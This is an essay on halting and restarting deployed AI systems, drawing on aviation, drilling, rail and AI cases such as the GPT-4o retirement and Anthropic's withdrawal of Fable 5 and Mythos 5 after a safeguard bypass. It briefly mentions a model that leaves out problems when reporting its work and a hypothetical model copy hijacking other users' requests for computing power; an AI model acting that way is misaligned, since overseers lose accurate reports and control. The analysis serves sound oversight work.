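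Reviewers who know about the Ethiopian crash will tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so a fair judgement has to rest on what the FAA knew in December 2018. Even so, the hormone trial's board had a better reason to continue than the FAA did. Both continued because the evidence was uncertain, but the board was running an experiment that would resolve the uncertainty, and the women knew about the warning signs and could stop taking the pills. Ordinary passenger flights could resolve the FAA's uncertainty only through another emergency, and the passengers didn't know their flights were serving as a test.

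An AI provider that wants "more data" before halting a system is usually closer to the FAA's position than to the hormone trial's. Its users rarely know about the warning sign, and unless someone compares them with a similar group, another month of use may not settle whether to halt the system. Like the hormone trial, the provider could tell users what it has seen and set a date for the next decision.

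Added safeguards are a good reason to continue if someone has tested them against the failure in question. OpenAI did more of this testing before releasing Astra than the FAA did before relying on pilots. It attacked its own filters, measured how often the model refused and reported unfavorable results. OpenAI discovered 17 days after the release that its weak point was responding to an alarm, when an automatic stop failed and staff hesitated. A company can rehearse this response with little effort by setting off an unannounced false alarm and timing how long staff take to stop the system.

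OpenAI's soundest decision was probably to stop the work in poorly secured environments and continue it elsewhere, because the danger in August came largely from where Astra was running and what it could reach. The same approach would have failed for the MAX, because every aircraft had the same software and any of them could have had a faulty sensor.

A threshold revision is much harder to defend when the evidence is already close to the threshold, even if the new version is better. OpenAI announced in August that it would rework its framework, less than two weeks after a model first came close to the Critical threshold. It appears to be adding requirements, since the old framework barely covered the dangers of training. In July, Anthropic narrowed the definition of one of its capability levels, and a sceptic can't easily tell whether better understanding or convenience motivated the change.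 A company could address that suspicion by publishing results under both the old and new definitions for a year.

Competition is the reason for releasing a model that companies are least likely to write down. When GPT-6.2 came out, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). That doesn't show that either fact affected the decision, and OpenAI had cancelled a launch seven weeks earlier under much the same pressure. But a rival's product would have been a poor reason to release a model that leaves out problems when reporting its work, because that fault exists whatever rivals release.

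## What does a halt cost, and when may the system restart?

Companies also keep doubtful systems running because stopping them is expensive for the company and disruptive for others. Customers lose a service, half-finished work gets stuck, and people turn to substitutes that may be worse. The person who has to apply a halting rule will have these consequences in mind and may decide to wait.

Airline pilots show how strong that reluctance can be. If an aircraft is too fast or badly lined up shortly before landing, the crew is supposed to "go around", or climb away and try again. This takes some fuel and a few minutes. Yet crews do it in only about 3% of such approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. Most of the other landings end safely, which presumably teaches pilots that they can ignore the rule.

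O'Brien and colleagues point out that an AI provider's contracts may guarantee a minimum level of availability or a quick repair, so a halt can put the provider in breach and create pressure to switch a dangerous model back on. They recommend that providers write an emergency exception into those contracts, agree on refunds in advance, and arrange fallbacks for customers whose own services affect people's safety.

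It may also be unclear who is allowed to stop the system. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used published safety frameworks and laws to reconstruct how a typical AI company governs its internal coding agents. They found that a named person could expand an agent's use, but no one was named who could pause or restrict it. Companies may have given someone that authority without saying so publicly. If they haven't, an employee who stops a system takes a personal risk.

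Staff may even stop reporting problems. A reviewer at the electricity supplier who has found ten wrong answers knows that one more will switch off the billing service and flood colleagues with phone calls. If the next answer is ambiguous, the reviewer may be tempted to mark it correct. This is a guess about incentives, but security teams have a similar problem called "alert fatigue", in which people who get too many false alarms stop treating any alarm as urgent. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering some answers, and a high one for a shutdown. Reviewers have less reason to hold back a report that leads to a mild response.

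### What users lost with GPT-4o

OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. In August 2025 it replaced the model with GPT-5 at short notice, but soon restored it for paying subscribers after strong protests from users. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but that could mean several hundred thousand people. More than 21,000 signed a petition to save it, and one woman told the BBC that she had cried over the "death" of her AI husband, as Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*.

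*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Among about 57,000 posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found slightly more posts about OpenAI's handling of the change than about people's experiences with GPT-4o. Both studies cover people who chose to protest, so they can't show what a typical user lost.

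OpenAI described the retirement as an ordinary product decision, not a safety measure. But the first attempt to retire the model came after reports of psychotic episodes among users, according to The Decoder, and a support group has since collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. The people most upset by the removal may therefore include some whom the model was harming. Their distress is a harm, but a poor reason to keep the model running. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) raises the possibility that users' attachment keeps such systems in service longer than makes technical sense, and OpenAI's reversal in August fits that description.

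A provider can make the loss easier to bear. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) reviews research in which people who had been warned that an AI interaction would end felt less loss than people whose interaction ended suddenly, especially if they were strongly attached. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that users who thought a change was reversible got stuck trying to fix their companion. A provider should therefore say plainly whether a halt is temporary or final. Two weeks' warning is reasonable for an outdated model, but a chatbot that is encouraging suicide should be stopped without that delay, and the provider has to offer help at the moment it stops the service.

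### When the substitute is worse

Suppose the supplier's chatbot gets 3% of billing questions wrong, and the supplier stops it from answering billing questions. Staff now have several times their usual workload and get 5% wrong, so the halt has increased the number of customers who receive wrong information. (The numbers are invented.) Other customers give up on the phone queue and ask a general-purpose chatbot, which doesn't have the supplier's prices.

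The supplier can find out whether the fallback is worse than the chatbot only if it also measures the fallback, as Amsterdam did when it tested its caseworkers for bias. If the fallback is worse, the supplier should usually improve it before an emergency. Until then, it might halt the chatbot only on questions that the staff handle better.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The largest known halt of a deployed AI model was not caused by a halting condition. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

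Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the company received an export control directive from the US government ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the directive gave no details of the security concern. The order applied immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its older models running.

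Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected that the weakness was narrow, that nobody had shown it had led to harm, and that other companies' public models could produce the same results. It also argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases of advanced models. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process with clear rules and a technical basis.

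Anthropic was judging its own product, which is a reason for caution, but it later tested the claim about other models and found that several weaker ones could do everything described in the report. Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and if that finding is right, the halt did little to limit attackers. The government could still have used the option-value argument to defend a short pause to find out how far the weakness extended, but it gave Anthropic no public list of questions to answer or conditions to meet.

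The directive's scope didn't fit the problem either, because a way around a safeguard works just as well for American users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls that identify users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic could have kept serving its American customers in June, but any of them could still have exploited the weakness.

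The fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to an older model. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong.

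On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. Anthropic's cloud partners and the remaining Mythos 5 users had to wait for separate arrangements.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for such weaknesses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates each weakness by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily others could discover the method. The June case would presumably have scored low on the first criterion. A shared scale could give governments a threshold, but if each developer scores its own models, it will be another trigger that developers judge for themselves.

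### A stopped system can still be dangerous

A train parked in an unsafe state helps explain the EU AI Act's phrase "a halt in a safe state". On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil for the night on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure.

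That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. Air then slowly leaked out of the brakes, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the town centre, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The firefighters had a good reason to shut off the engine, but the engine had to keep running to hold the train in place. Canadian regulators responded with rules for how crews must secure a parked train. They also banned crews from leaving unattended on main track any locomotives coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

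Software can fail in the same way. Suppose that every Sunday the supplier's agent renews the blocks that prevent seriously ill customers from having their electricity cut off. Staff discover that the agent is sending refunds to the wrong people and shut it down. The refunds stop, but the following Sunday nobody renews the blocks, and the disconnection system starts cutting off people who depend on medical equipment.

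Before the agent is deployed, the supplier therefore has to list everything that depends on it running and decide who or what will take over. A safe state should last even if nobody is watching. Chemical plants often achieve this by arranging their valves so that a loss of power moves the process towards safety. The supplier could likewise make the blocks stay in place until a person removes them.

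Some work has to finish before a system halts. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, it let aircraft already in the air fly on to their next planned landing. Similarly, when a passenger pulls the alarm on a London Underground train between stations, the driver may carry on to the next platform, where people can get out. But passengers have to know that someone has heard them. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station, and passengers who pulled the alarm saw no response and couldn't open the doors. About thirteen people, some of them children, climbed out onto the track.

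Stop commands also need protection from impostors. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative powers because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Anyone should be able to raise an alarm, but a command that can delete records or transfer control should require proof of identity.

### Proof of repair or a date?

In January 2013 the batteries of two Boeing 787s failed within days of each other, and the FAA grounded the model in the United States. Its order set no return date and allowed airlines to fly each aircraft again once they had modified its battery system using an FAA-approved method.

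The FAA let 787 flights resume that April, more than a year before the American accident investigators published their final report. Boeing had redesigned the battery and put it in a steel enclosure that vents smoke out of the aircraft, so that a failure would not spread even if engineers had not found its exact cause. In January 2014 a battery cell overheated in a 787 parked in Tokyo, and the enclosure contained the damage.

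The US government took the other approach after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010. The Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. Hornbeck, which supplied vessels to the industry, sued along with others, and a federal judge blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded.

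The department withdrew the moratorium and issued a second one with much the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt and awarded more than $500,000 in legal fees, but an appeals court reversed this because his injunction had covered only the first order. Meanwhile, drilling companies had moved rigs out of the Gulf. According to a later study that Perez cites, roughly 60,000 jobs were lost and deepwater permits fell by 71%. Two drilling companies eventually went bankrupt. The moratorium's effects are hard to separate from those of the oil spill, but some of the damage clearly outlasted the halt.

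A fixed halt period rarely suits everyone it covers. Six months was too long for the owner of a safe rig, who could do nothing to shorten it, and might have been too short for a dangerous rig. The 787 order also covered a whole fleet, but every aircraft had the same battery system, and each airline could end its own grounding by making the repair. A regulator that wants to halt every product built on one AI model therefore needs evidence that the products share the fault. If the fault lies in how one company connected the model to its payment system, the other companies' products should keep running.

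### What should a restart require?

The electricity supplier's original rule let the chatbot resume once a corrected version made no more than 5 errors in 500 test conversations. This is a weak test. A chatbot that still gets 2% of its answers wrong, twice the acceptable rate, has about a 6.5% chance of passing. If the supplier can repeat the test, that chatbot has about a 50% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A properly repaired chatbot, with an error rate of 1%, fails 38% of the time.

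A longer test fixes both problems. With 2,000 conversations and a limit of 28 errors, the repaired chatbot passes about 97% of the time and the faulty one about 3%. A better restart rule for the supplier might read:

The supplier must show either why the answers were wrong or that it has blocked the questions that produced them. The corrected chatbot then gets two attempts to complete 2,000 test conversations, which an outside auditor chooses and marks, with no more than 28 errors. If it passes, it answers only one billing question in ten for two weeks, while reviewers read 1,000 of its answers a day and switch it off again if more than 20 are wrong. If it has not returned within 60 days, the board decides whether to extend the halt or withdraw the chatbot, and publishes its reasons.

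The 787 case shows why the rule accepts containment as an alternative to a known cause. Requiring a full explanation could keep a safe system off for years, particularly an AI model, because developers often can't say exactly why a model behaves as it does. But containment needs its own evidence, so the auditor's test should include reworded versions of the questions that led to the failure, because a filter may block only the original wording.

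The restart needs an auditor because the people who repaired the chatbot want it to pass. Getting outside approval can be slow. When AstraZeneca paused a Covid vaccine trial in 2020 after a participant fell ill, it needed approval from regulators in several countries before the trial could fully resume. One auditor is enough for a chatbot that misquotes bills. For any model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, O'Brien and colleagues want outside testers and an extremely high bar for restarting, and they accept that some of these models should never return.

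The limited return protects people if the test missed something, because a system that answers only one question in ten exposes a tenth as many customers to a failed repair. Reviewers also have to check whether the repair has caused new problems, such as Fable 5 now refusing some harmless requests.

If the evidence is still unclear at the review date, the outcome depends on who ordered the halt. Perez proposes that emergency government orders state their reasons and expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. This protects a company from a halt that continues only because an official has lost interest in the case. When a company has halted its own system, the safer default is to leave it off, since the company can gather the missing evidence and has a strong incentive to do so quickly.

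### Graded halts and evasions

A graded halt removes part of a service. It is less disruptive than a shutdown, so people will order it sooner, and it is often the better choice. If the supplier's chatbot misreads one tariff, blocking questions about that tariff ends the harm while everyone else still gets answers.

A restriction works only if it covers the fault. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that starts giving users irrelevant answers in the middle of the night. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential customers, but those customers keep getting irrelevant answers to about 15% of their requests. Staff conclude that someone has hacked the service. Because they don't know the cause, they shut the model down completely without waiting to wake the chief executive. They discover only afterwards that one copy of the model had been hijacking other users' requests to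 get more computing power. They decide not to bring back earlier versions until they know whether those would do the same.

Real cases can be harder to judge. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars over Autosteer, part of its Autopilot system, because drivers could too easily stop paying attention. The recall was a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and the cars stayed in use. That was a reasonable first step, since Autosteer is safer with an attentive driver. But the following April, after updated cars had crashed, the safety regulator began investigating whether the update was adequate. A stricter graded halt would have switched off Autosteer until tests showed that the warnings kept drivers attentive.

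OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o was partial too. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that other companies can still build products on the model. This makes sense if the aim is to simplify ChatGPT's menu, but it would leave an obvious gap in protection against delusions, because a companion app could offer the same model to the same people.

A graded halt, which restricts a system without shutting it down, is an evasion when the provider chooses the restriction to limit its own losses rather than to stop the harm. X's decision to limit Grok's image tool to paying users looks like an example, since requiring a subscription does not protect the women shown in the images. A provider that uses a graded halt should have to predict how far the harm will fall and by when. For example, if the supplier blocks answers about one tariff and reviewers still find more than 10 wrong answers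 the next day, it should switch off all billing answers without another meeting.
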